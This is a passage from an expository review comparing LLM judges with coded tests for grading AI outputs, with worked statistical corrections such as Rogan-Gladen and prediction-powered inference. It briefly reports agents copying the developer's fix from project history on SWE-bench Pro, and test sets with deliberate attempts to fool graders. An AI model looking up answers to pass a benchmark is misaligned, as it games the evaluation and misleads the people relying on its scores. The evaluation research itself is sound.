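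A single overall agreement figure can also hide criteria on which a judge does badly. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends checking a judge on each criterion separately, because a judge that detects missing facts may be bad at detecting unsafe advice. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) shows that agreement also varies by task. GPT-4o's kappa with human experts was 0.88 for the quality of medical images but lower for mental health questions.

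### What a test's verdict covers

The test `assert isLeapYear(1900) == false` measures whether the function returns `false` for 1900, and no study is needed to establish that. It is almost perfectly valid for this purpose, but it does not measure whether the function is correct for any other year, how fast it runs, or whether another programmer could understand it.

Tests become invalid when people take a pass to mean more than the test checks. A pass on SWE-bench Verified shows that a patch makes certain tests succeed. Many people take it to show that the patch resolves the issue, which is usually true, or that a project could use the patch. Maintainers who reviewed such patches often disagreed with the second claim. The `get_annotation` test isn't valid even for the issue it was meant to check.

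A judge's prompt can cover everything a test leaves out, such as clarity, tone and whether a fix is sensible. People use judges for this breadth, but it also makes it harder to see what the verdict covers. Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study found it easier to tell when code didn't match their criteria than when an LLM grader didn't. They found LLM graders harder to trust because they could read the code and correct it. One participant said this worked for functions of up to about ten lines. For anything longer, they would look at the results instead, as one has to with a judge.

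### If human labels are a poor standard

All these comparisons treat human ratings as the standard, which some researchers think is a mistake. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that people disagree with one another, miss errors in long answers and favour answers that fit their own false beliefs. They had people compare similar answers in pairs, and on the harder comparisons, preferences were inconsistent in about a third of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Making one person's pairwise preferences among six answers fit any consistent ranking would have meant changing 6.5 of those preferences on average. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, did somewhat better than the people but were still inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

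Feng and colleagues therefore propose assessing judges without human labels. Their method checks whether a judge's preference stays the same when two answers swap order, and whether its preferences are consistent with each other. A judge that prefers the first answer to the second and the second to the third should prefer the first to the third. Across 13 judges, these measures correlated at 0.80 and 0.89 with results on two labelled benchmarks.

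Those correlations make the method an easy way to screen out bad judges, but it can't replace labels. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would get a perfect score, because length doesn't depend on the order of the answers and always gives a consistent ranking. The researchers also needed the two labelled benchmarks to show that consistency was related to accuracy.

Some of the trouble with human labels is noise, which averaging reduces. If one rater's scores have reliability $R_1$, the average of $k$ raters has reliability

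$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1}$$

In the study of interview interpretations, the reliability of individual raters was 0.49 to 0.55, and averaging three raters raised it to 0.74 to 0.78, as the formula predicts. But averaging can't correct the ratings if the whole panel is rating something other than the intended quality, as SummEval's crowdworkers seem to have done.

Labels can often be checked against a record or a test rather than an opinion. A receipt is a better standard than an employee's memory for whether a customer bought a jacket 35 days ago, and a biopsy can overrule a physician's view of a diagnosis. For other qualities, the aim is to measure people's reactions, and the difficulty is asking the right people. If the shop wants to know whether its replies make customers feel fairly treated, it should ask the customers, not the employees who know the returns policy best.

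## Tests and learned evaluators compared on the same outputs

Researchers usually study tests and learned evaluators on different outputs, so the error rates of the two are hard to compare. A few studies have run both on the same outputs. When the two disagree, researchers need a third source to determine which is wrong, and how informative their results are depends largely on the source they choose.

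### Reading the file or the screenshot

In *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), tests agreed with human graders clearly more often than an LLM judge did. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, including spreadsheets, browsers and drawing programs. An agent does each task using screenshots, mouse clicks and typing, and a test then checks the result against about seven criteria. People graded 120 of the agents' attempts. The tests' verdicts matched the human verdicts on 113 (94%), and the LLM judge's matched on 95 (79%).

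The judge read a log of the agent's actions, picked out the steps that seemed relevant and looked at screenshots from those steps. It could request more screenshots, but many mistakes are hard to see in a screenshot. If an agent types two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screenshot looks almost the same. The test detects the difference because it reads the contents of each cell.

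The two graders were closer on individual criteria, agreeing with people 97.3% and 92.2% of the time. The gap is wider for whole tasks because one wrong verdict on a list of seven criteria can change whether the task counts as done.

AI agents rather than people wrote the tests, producing a program to inspect each application, and models also generated the tasks and criteria. The first versions of the tests agreed with people 85% of the time, about six points more often than the judge did. To improve them, the researchers had an agent attempt 450 fairly easy tasks and compared each test's verdict with an LLM evaluator's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the researchers traced 76 of these disagreements to faults in the tests. Their system repaired 68 of the 76, which raised agreement with people to 94%. Repairs prompted by the LLM evaluator's verdicts therefore account for about nine of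 the fifteen points by which the tests beat the judge.

The tests did well because they could read the application's data and because the agents kept running and fixing them. Neither advantage required a human author who knew the requirement.

The people used the same lists of criteria as the two graders, so all three would have missed a requirement that wasn't on a list. Wei and colleagues also left out 17 tasks with a criterion that code couldn't reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes, so their comparison covers only tasks that suit tests.

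### The same evidence for both graders

An LLM judge can do much better when it gets the same evidence as the coded test. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents that answer calls to a utility company about bills and payments. They divided the requirements for 97 calls into 744 small checks, such as whether the agent quoted a payment plan before creating it. They then gave a program and two LLM judges the same parts of the transcript and records of the agent's actions. The judges agreed with the program on 99.1% and 98.9% of the checks.

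That left 15 disagreements. The researchers reviewed them and found the judge right in 7 and the program right in 8. All the program's mistakes came from interpreting speech. For example, it misread spoken postal codes and confused the number of payments in a plan with its length in months. When the judges were wrong, they had overlooked a clause, missed that an agent had switched a setting off and on again, or given a verdict that didn't fit the evidence they quoted.

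The researchers point out that the 99.1% figure measures agreement between two fallible graders, which could both be wrong about the same check. All of the researchers work for Veris AI, which built the simulation platform. Still, the disagreements split evenly, so they give no reason to prefer either grader overall.

The judge's success seems to have depended on how the researchers presented the requirements. It agreed with the program on 85 of 88 calls when they gave it explicit checks with matching evidence, but on only 76 when they used more general statements of what the agent should do. The researchers changed the wording and the evidence together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

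In the same study, another model played the customer, who could hear the agent but couldn't see what it did in the billing system. If the agent said it had recorded a payment, for instance, the customer had no way to check. In the main experiment, the customer considered its goal met in 2,072 calls, but 54% of those calls failed the grading.

### Targeted tests against weaker and stronger judges

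*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) studies simulators that language models write to answer what-if questions, such as when a loan application would be finished if one clerk were away for a morning.

A simulator can reproduce every past record and still answer what-if questions wrongly. In the records of one loan process, every applicant took exactly one day to complete a form. A model wrote a simulator that ignored the recorded times and always used one day. The simulator matched the records, but when the researchers asked what would happen if an applicant finished in one second, it still added a day.

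The researchers wrote tests that can catch this even when the correct answer is unknown. One test adds an hour to another applicant's time and checks whether that applicant's results change. If they don't, the simulator is ignoring the input, and its answers to questions about that input can't be trusted. To find out which answers were wrong, the researchers used reference simulators that they had checked against separately written programs. This standard is more reliable than anyone's opinion, but it works only for questions with exact answers.

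Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, and the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged some of the same answers. The researchers compared each judge with the tests at an equal number of accepted answers, and the table shows how many of the answers each accepted were wrong.

| Judge | Answers in the sample | Wrong answers the judge trusted | Wrong answers the tests trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, judging each answer | 2,028 | 20 | 3 |
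| Haiku, able to run the simulator | 679 | 8 | 0 |
| Haiku, judging the simulator as a whole | 6,352 | 196 | 5 |
| Sonnet, judging each answer | 101 | 0 | 0 |

Haiku accepted more wrong answers than the tests did in all three arrangements. When it had access to the simulator, it could have run the same kind of test itself, but it used the simulator for only 42% of the answers and judged the rest by reading them.

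With no limit on how many answers it could accept, Sonnet accepted 95 of the 101, while the tests accepted 85. Neither accepted a wrong answer. The sample contained at most four wrong answers, too few to estimate how often Sonnet would accept one. But the six answers Sonnet rejected included every wrong one, which is unlikely to be luck. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues found that the difference in how many correct answers the two graders accepted could be due to chance.

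The tests' success also depended on targeting the right input. The simulators written by Haiku and Sonnet gave 277 wrong answers. Of these, 205 passed the generic tests, which tried randomly chosen kinds of change, and 5 passed the targeted tests. About 3.4% of the answers that passed the generic tests were wrong, compared with 1.1% of those that Haiku trusted in the first row of the table. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a weak judge can be better than a badly targeted test.

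### When a model supplies the truth

In May 2026 Datacurve, the startup that made the DeepSWE benchmark, published an audit that used an LLM to check the tests in DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and collected three attempts at every task from each of ten model configurations. The LLM then decided whether each attempt really solved the task.

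| Benchmark | Tests accepted a wrong attempt | Tests rejected a correct attempt |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Datacurve gives slightly different figures for SWE-bench Pro on its website, 8% and 25%. It is also unclear what the percentages are shares of. VentureBeat writes that the tests were wrong about roughly a third of the attempts, which matches the sum of 8.5% and 24%. That sum is the overall error rate only if both figures are shares of all attempts. If 8.5% is a share of the wrong attempts and 24% a share of the correct ones, the overall error rate is between the two.

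Datacurve has a commercial interest in the result, since the audit makes its own product look far better than a competitor's. A larger problem is that the audit treated the analyser's verdict as the truth. It recorded a false rejection by the tests if the analyser approved a faulty patch that they had correctly failed, and a false acceptance if the analyser objected to a good patch that they had passed. Some of the errors in the table may therefore be the analyser's.

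The gap between the two benchmarks is harder to explain by analyser error, because the same analyser graded both and would have had to be much less accurate on SWE-bench Pro than on DeepSWE. Evidence that doesn't depend on the analyser also gives reason to expect fewer false rejections on DeepSWE. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes DeepSWE's tests as hand-written to check observable behaviour instead of one particular implementation, and OpenAI found serious faults in SWE-bench Pro's tests.

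The 0.3% figure is much less credible, because Yao and colleagues refuted 43.5% of the passing attempts they examined on DeepSWE. The two figures come from different attempts and may use different denominators, but those differences can't plausibly explain such a large gap. An analyser that reads a patch can miss the same fault that the tests missed, and the audit then records the two as agreeing.

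### Tests written by models

Yao and colleagues' agents already had a finished patch when they wrote a test. Writing a test in advance that will accept every valid solution is harder. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to do this for 222 tasks from existing agent benchmarks. Each model saw only the instructions and environment that an agent solving the task would see. The study then ran the models' tests on 4,993 hidden cases, which included several valid solutions to most tasks, ordinary mistakes, and deliberate attempts to fool the test.

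The models' tests rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best combined result, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones.

Suppose its tests graded 1,000 solutions, half of them valid, with these error rates. They would pass 337 valid solutions and 27 invalid ones, so 93% of the passes would be correct. They would fail 473 invalid solutions and 163 valid ones, so about a quarter of the failures would be wrong. A developer who used these tests to choose training data would get mostly valid examples but lose a third of the valid ones available, and might lose every example of some valid approach.

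In detailed records for nine of the models, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from tests that failed every solution to a task, valid or not. Running such a test on one solution known to be correct would expose the fault, but the agents had no such solution, so they had to write trial solutions of their own.

One of the tasks shows why these trials often failed to reveal the problem. An agent at a bank has to submit a credit-card application and record why a customer wanted to close an account. GPT-6 Astra's test listed the tools the agent could use and rejected any solution that used others. The list left out a read-only tool for looking up the customer's past disputes, which the task allowed. All nine valid solutions in the hidden cases used this tool, so the test rejected them. The model's own trial solution didn't use it, so the trial couldn't have revealed the omission. That trial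 didn't pass either, because the model had used up its allowance for running code. The model acknowledged that it hadn't finished checking the test but submitted it anyway.

Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty tests of this kind. For eight, the models had tried only solutions that the mistaken check happened to allow. For the other eight, no valid solution had ever passed. The researchers chose these cases to explain failures they had already seen, so the even split doesn't show how common each cause is.

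Trying more invalid solutions wouldn't have helped, because a test with an unjustified check usually rejects them, perhaps for the wrong reason, and its author takes the rejection as a success. The developer who wrote pylint's `get_annotation` test for a single change was in much the same position as these models.

Yin and colleagues treated the benchmarks' official tests as ground truth, after dropping 45 of the 267 tasks because their official grading was defective. In 35 of those 45, all from Terminal-Bench, the program that read the results counted skipped tests as passes. Since the remaining official tests define the right verdict, a model that correctly disagreed with one would be marked wrong, and the study can't measure how much better the official tests are than the models' tests.

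The instructions and tools around a model also make a large difference. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran one model, GLM-5.2, inside seven agent programs and had it write tests for customer-service tasks. The tests' agreement with the official verdicts (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.16 to 0.73. It rose to 0.79 when the researchers added a list of the evidence the test would receive, a library of rules for each field, and nine principles for writing tests. These tests also erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, but three of the researchers worked on both projects, so this doesn't independently confirm the finding.

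The tests in *OpenComputer* were much better than those in *VerifierBench*, although models wrote both. This is probably because agents in *OpenComputer* built a reusable inspection program for each application, tried it on the running software and repaired it after seeing real attempts. In *VerifierBench*, the models wrote a new test for every task, with at most 20 chances to run code in the task's environment and no feedback on whether the result was right.

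### Which way judges err

Judges can also be too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, showed five models short programs, each with a description of what it should do. Half of the programs were the benchmarks' reference solutions and half had known bugs. The models had to decide, without running each program, whether it met its description. The table gives results for 164 correct programs from HumanEval, a set of small coding exercises, and their faulty counterparts.

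| Judge and what it had to write | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o, verdict and explanation | 58.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, verdict, explanation and fix | 73.2% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, verdict, explanation and fix | 36.0% | 0.6% |

Asking for an explanation and a fix made both models stricter. The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't have led GPT-4o to reject a program. The request for a fix may have suggested that the program needed one.

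On a second set of exercises, the longer prompts made GPT-4o reject almost all of the 19 buggy programs it had accepted before. But asking for just a verdict and an explanation also made it reject nearly 200 more correct programs, and asking for a fix as well raised that to 267. With equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, asking for the fix too is worthwhile only if accepting a bug does at least 14 times as much harm as rejecting good code.

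Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 of the judges' explanations for rejecting correct programs. Of these, 48% were claims that the logic was wrong, and 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description. The second group resembles overspecified tests, except that a judge can add a new requirement each time it evaluates a program. Some of these rejections may be defensible, since a reference solution can miss something its description requires.

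The models in this study are now old, but newer judges can also wrongly fail outputs more often than they wrongly pass them. Meyer and colleagues checked 116 verdicts from their main experiment that they suspected were wrong. They found that the judge had wrongly failed 43 calls and wrongly passed only one. The way they picked these verdicts may have made wrongful failures easier to find.

Other judges accept too many wrong answers. In *SLMJury*, small models had to decide whether a solution to an exercise was correct. They were shown the right answer, and a program checked their verdicts by comparing final answers. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 8B to be lenient, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6%, apparently because it began to accept wrong answers that showed a reasonable attempt. Telling another small model, Phi-4-mini, to be strict cut its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%, because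 it began to reject correct answers. The same instructions lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only about a tenth of a point when it gave a quick verdict.

Judges therefore have no single characteristic direction of error. The prompt can push a weak judge toward either kind of error, and sometimes it adds many errors of one kind while removing few of the other. A team that measures a judge's error rates will have to measure them again after changing the judge's instructions, even if only to ask for an explanation.

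### Which requirements suit each grader

Code has an advantage over learned evaluators when someone can specify in advance where the result will be recorded and what it should be. Examples include checking whether two words are in separate cells or whether a payment went through. Zhang and colleagues told their model to trust recorded results over the agent's own account whenever those results are relevant to a requirement.

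Good tests are harder to write when a task can be done in many valid ways. In *VerifierBench*, the models' tests accepted 79% of valid solutions when an agent only had to call certain functions with certain values. They accepted 40% when the agent had to change a program, and 28% when it had to carry out a series of actions that left an account or database in the right state. Checking the final state of a database is a good way to test the result, but a test that also restricts the steps the agent takes can reject valid work.

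Judges are more useful when the same fact can be expressed in many ways. A voice agent can quote a bill as "sixty-five fifty-two" or "sixty-five dollars and fifty-two cents", and a model recognises both without anyone listing them. It can also be hard to tell from a diagram's file whether an arrow appears to join the right boxes, even if the file records both. Wei and colleagues had a model check such criteria by looking at the picture. They didn't include those tasks in their comparison, so it gives no evidence of how accurate the model was.

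A judge can also look at how an agent reached its result. SWE-bench Pro gave agents a copy of each project's full history, which included the developer's fix. Datacurve's analyser found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had looked up the fix in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed. A test that runs the finished patch can't distinguish a copied fix from an original one. A person or a model has to notice the copying before people know to remove the history, as DeepSWE does, or to write a program that searches the agent's log for the relevant commands.

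A judge can also do better than tests when the rules change. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues added one worker to a team in the loan process and another in a pharmacy, then asked the old simulators new questions. Of the simulators' answers, 47% were wrong. The targeted tests rejected all of the answers, which let no errors through but left nothing to use. The researchers also had Haiku work out its own answers from the new rules, and trusted a simulator only when its answer matched Haiku's. This let them answer 47% of the questions with no mistakes.

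## Measuring and correcting a fallible judge

A judge that makes mistakes can still give a good estimate of how many outputs are right if someone has measured how often it makes each kind of mistake.

Two rates are enough to describe the errors of a grader that only passes or fails outputs. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct outputs that it passes, and *specificity* is the share of wrong outputs that it fails. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 rejects 10% of correct outputs and accepts 30% of wrong ones.

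If a judge passes 30% of wrong outputs and 90% of right ones, its reported pass rate rises only from 30% to 90% as the true rate rises from 0% to 100%, so a real improvement of ten points looks like six. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge with these rates to show that raw scores are too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. The two kinds of mistake cancel only when 75% of the outputs are right.

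### Working back from the reported rate

Let $\theta$ be the true pass rate, $p$ the rate the judge reports, $q_1$ its sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The judge passes the right outputs it recognises and the wrong ones it misses:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives $p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\theta + (1 - q_0)$, and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

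This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If the judge described above passes 70% of outputs, the estimated share that are right is (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1), or 66.7%. To check this, suppose 2,000 of 3,000 outputs are right. The judge passes 1,800 of the right ones and 300 of the 1,000 wrong ones, for a total of 2,100, or 70%.

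The correction also works for tests. GPT-6 Astra's tests in *VerifierBench* had a sensitivity of 0.674 and a specificity of 0.946. If half of the solutions are valid, the tests pass only 36.4% of all solutions, and applying the formula to that figure recovers the true 50%.

The formula corrects only the total. About 86% of the outputs that the 70% judge passes are correct, but the formula doesn't identify the other 14%.

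The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong outputs equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the other numbers. If this judge passed 25% of outputs, the estimate would be an impossible −8%, and the team would know that its sample was unlucky or its error rates were wrong.

### Estimating the gap directly

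Somebody has to label outputs by hand to find the judge's error rates, and the same labels can correct the score more directly. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the judge's average score on the outputs that nobody has labelled. It then adds the average gap between human and judge on a random labelled sample:

$$\hat\theta = p_{\text{unlabelled}} + (h_{\text{labelled}} - p_{\text{labelled}})$$

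Here $\hat\theta$ is the estimated true rate, each $p$ is the judge's average score on that group of outputs, and $h$ is the average of the human labels. The method works regardless of why the judge is biased, and for numerical scores as well as passes and failures, but it relies on the human labels being correct.

Suppose the online shop has 10,300 refund decisions, two thirds of them right. Employees label 300 at random, and the judge grades everything. On the labelled decisions, the results are:

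| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees say right | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Employees say wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 210 | 90 | 300 |

The judge also passes 7,000 of the 10,000 unlabelled decisions. On the labelled ones, it passed ten more than the employees did, so the average gap is −10/300, or −3.3 points. PPI gives 70% minus 3.3 points, or 66.7%. With these tidy numbers, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives the same answer, but the uncertainty is different:

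| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 70.0% | ±0.9 points |
| The 300 human labels alone | 66.7% | ±5.3 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 66.7% | ±7.0 points |
| PPI | 66.7% | ±4.7 points |
| PPI with a tuned weight | 66.7% | ±4.2 points |

The raw score has by far the smallest margin of error, but it is the only estimate whose margin excludes the true rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the judge, because it divides the noise in the labels by a J of 0.6. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples.

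PPI++, the tuned version, starts from the human average and applies only part of the judge's adjustment. The weight on that adjustment is 0 for a useless judge, which leaves the human average unchanged, and about 0.62 in this example. Even grading an unlimited number of decisions with the judge would shrink plain PPI's margin only from 4.7 to 4.6 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having 300 human labels.

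Real judges can also be too inaccurate for the Rogan-Gladen correction to be useful. Lee and colleagues tested seven on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes on chatbot answers, and none would have given a more precise estimate than the human votes alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to help.

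### Reusing one set of labels for two models

The Rogan-Gladen correction has the advantage of needing no new labels when the share of right decisions changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose only half of the shop's decisions are right next month. The judge will rate 60% of them as right, and the correction will give 50%. Reusing last month's PPI gap would give 56.7%, because that gap depended on the share of decisions that were right.

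It is therefore tempting to measure a judge once and apply the correction to every model it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tried this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

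| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned PPI, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates made a wrong estimate much worse and still gave an interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so no single pair of error rates could describe both. Tuned PPI got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

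Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero before sharing labels between them. But that check isn't sufficient. On the mathematics questions, the difference in J could have been zero and the two models were almost equally accurate (0.3 points apart), yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. If J is low for either model, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the method that gives the nicest result.

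### Small samples and high agreement

Many researchers label a small sample, report good agreement between the judge and people, and then analyse the judge's scores as if people had given them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows what this can lead to, using 860 real essays on four topics by English learners. Six LLM judges scored every essay, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On 30 essays per topic, the average agreed well with trained human raters (weighted kappa of 0.66).

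A standard statistical test on the judges' scores found a difference between the topics that would arise by chance about once in 5,000 tries. The trained raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference. The judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and slightly underrated those on another. After a PPI correction with the 120 labelled essays, the difference was no longer significant. Arawjo repeated the analysis 300 times, choosing the essays to label at random each time, and the corrected test found a difference in 5% of the repeats, which is the rate of false alarms it should have.

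Higher agreement doesn't remove this danger. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, false findings were most common when the judge and the people agreed closely. This is probably because even a small bias towards one group looks significant when the judge's scores have little random error. For pass/fail verdicts, Cohen's kappa was a better guide, but even at a kappa of 0.81, false findings could occur 37% of the time.

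How much a judge adds to $m$ human labels depends on $\rho$, the correlation between its scores and the human ones. If there are $N$ outputs in total, the labels are worth about

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 - \rho^2(1 - m/N)}$$

labels without a judge. In the essay study, 30 labels per topic were worth 47. In the refund example, $\rho^2$ is 0.38 and the 300 labels are worth 476. Arawjo suggests at least 30 labels for each condition being compared, never fewer than 15, and dropping the judge if $\rho^2$ is below about 0.2. People should choose the labelled outputs at random and mustn't also use them to improve the judge's prompt. Otherwise the prompt may suit those particular outputs, and the judge will look more accurate than it is.

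A judge that matches people on all 30 outputs in a sample could still disagree with them on almost 10% of the rest, but PPI would treat it as flawless. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements for each condition, one in each direction, and disclosing them.

### How many labels a judge can save

With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the formula above simplifies to $m/(1 - \rho^2)$. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can do better with pass/fail verdicts and a random labelled sample. They then ask what happens when developers use an existing model to judge a new one that may be better.

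Their main theorem assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the new model's answers are. In that case, $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many outputs it grades.

Suppose a new model gets 900 of every 1,000 answers right, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 verdicts. How much the judge helps depends on which mistakes it makes:

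| The judge's 100 mistakes | $\rho^2$ | Value of 1,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| All false rejections | 0.44 | 1,800 |
| Half false rejections, half false acceptances | 0.20 | About 1,250 |
| All false acceptances | 0 | 1,000 |

In the best case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken. In the worst case, it passes every answer and adds no information. The judge is 90% accurate in all three cases, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how many labels it will save.

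The researchers also checked real models, using one model's answers as the key for grading others on a multiple-choice benchmark. The best possible saving stayed below half except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the saving came close to half for some models but never reached it. These models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on the choice of model.

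An uncorrected judge can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and two more accurate models also get those 80 right. The first model gets 5 of the other 20 right, and the second gets 15. Graded against the judge's answers, the first scores 95% and the second 85%, although their true scores are 85% and 95%.

The limit applies only if judging is about as hard as doing the task. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with half as many errors as the model it grades could make each label as useful as up to four labels without the judge. A refund judge that looks up the purchase record may well have that advantage. Labelling different groups of outputs separately can also help a little, though in their experiments the gain seldom exceeded a factor of two for the strongest models.

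### Labels that a model made

All of these corrections assume that the labels are right, but people sometimes save effort by having a model produce them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) discloses that it validated a judge on 54 folders of code, of which human experts had scored 15 and a model calibrated to those experts had labelled the other 39. Most of the reported agreement is therefore with another model.

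Mistakes that the labelling model shares with the judge do the most harm. In the refund example, the judge wrongly passed 30 of the 300 labelled decisions. Suppose a model had supplied the labels, and its only mistakes were to label 20 of those 30 as right. It would have counted 220 right decisions, and the judge's measured specificity would have been 0.875 instead of 0.7. Both corrections would then give 73.3%, which would double the error in the judge's raw score from 3.3 points too high to 6.7.

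In another common arrangement, researchers ask a model to write a wrong answer and then label it wrong without anyone reading it. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, July 2026) describes how this affected a study of Turkish and English. The judge, GLM, picked the correct answer over the wrong one 96% of the time in English but only 64% in Turkish. The gap remained when Ballı increased the number of items from 50 to 500. When a different model wrote the wrong answers, GLM's verdicts became perfectly consistent, which seemed to show that GLM had trouble judging one particular model's answers.

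Then Ballı read the Turkish items and found that a setting meant for one-word verdicts had also applied to the model writing the wrong answers, cutting them off after a few words. Of these, 81% were the beginning of a phrase like "Of course", and 12% were exact copies of the correct answer. After Ballı fixed the setting, GLM chose the correct answer 99% of the time. The larger sample and the controlled experiment hadn't exposed the fault because both measured only the judge's verdicts.

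A simple test can catch some faults of this kind. Ballı also took 50 true sentences and changed a number in each to make it false, except for 20 deliberately left unchanged. A program that compared each sentence with its original found all 20. When a model writes freely, there is no original to compare with, so Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each source before calculating anything. If 30% of the items are faulty, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item, but if only 10% are faulty, the same chance requires reading 44.

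Even correct labels may be useless for validating a judge. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that items made in different ways often also differ in surface features. If every wrong refund reply that a model wrote for the shop were shorter than the right ones, a judge that simply preferred longer replies would get a perfect score.

Models can still be useful as additional raters. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (July 2026) checked its judges against four people and two leading models, and reported agreement with each group separately. It checked the final labels rather than each small decision behind them, because mostly correct decisions can still combine into a wrong label.

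### When a measured accuracy expires

Suppose the shop switches to a new agent. Only half of the new agent's decisions are right, and its mistakes look more convincing, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5. Out of 1,000 decisions, the judge passes 450 of the 500 right ones and 250 of the 500 wrong ones. Its pass rate is still 70%, and the old correction still gives 66.7%, even though the share of wrong decisions has risen from a third to a half.

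Employees could detect the change by checking a small sample. Among 50 decisions that the judge had passed, they would find about 7 wrong ones with the old agent and about 18 with the new one.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately judges evaluate answers from newer models. They used three training methods to train three small models as judges on older, weaker models' answers to competition mathematics problems. Each judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair, and it got credit only if it chose correctly with the answers shown in both orders. Accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on answers from newer, stronger models in all nine cases.

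Stronger models' wrong answers may be harder to spot, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers trained judges on the stronger models' answers instead, eight of the nine did worse on the weaker models' answers than on the stronger models'. The judges evidently did better on the kind of answer they had trained on. Training on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

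Questions that judges hadn't seen in training had an even larger effect, lowering accuracy in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. The performance of a judge without special training can also vary by subject. In Fiedler's results, Mistral Large's J for Gemma's answers was 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a correction that allows a judge's error rates to differ between groups of outputs, which may help when a team knows in advance which groups matter.

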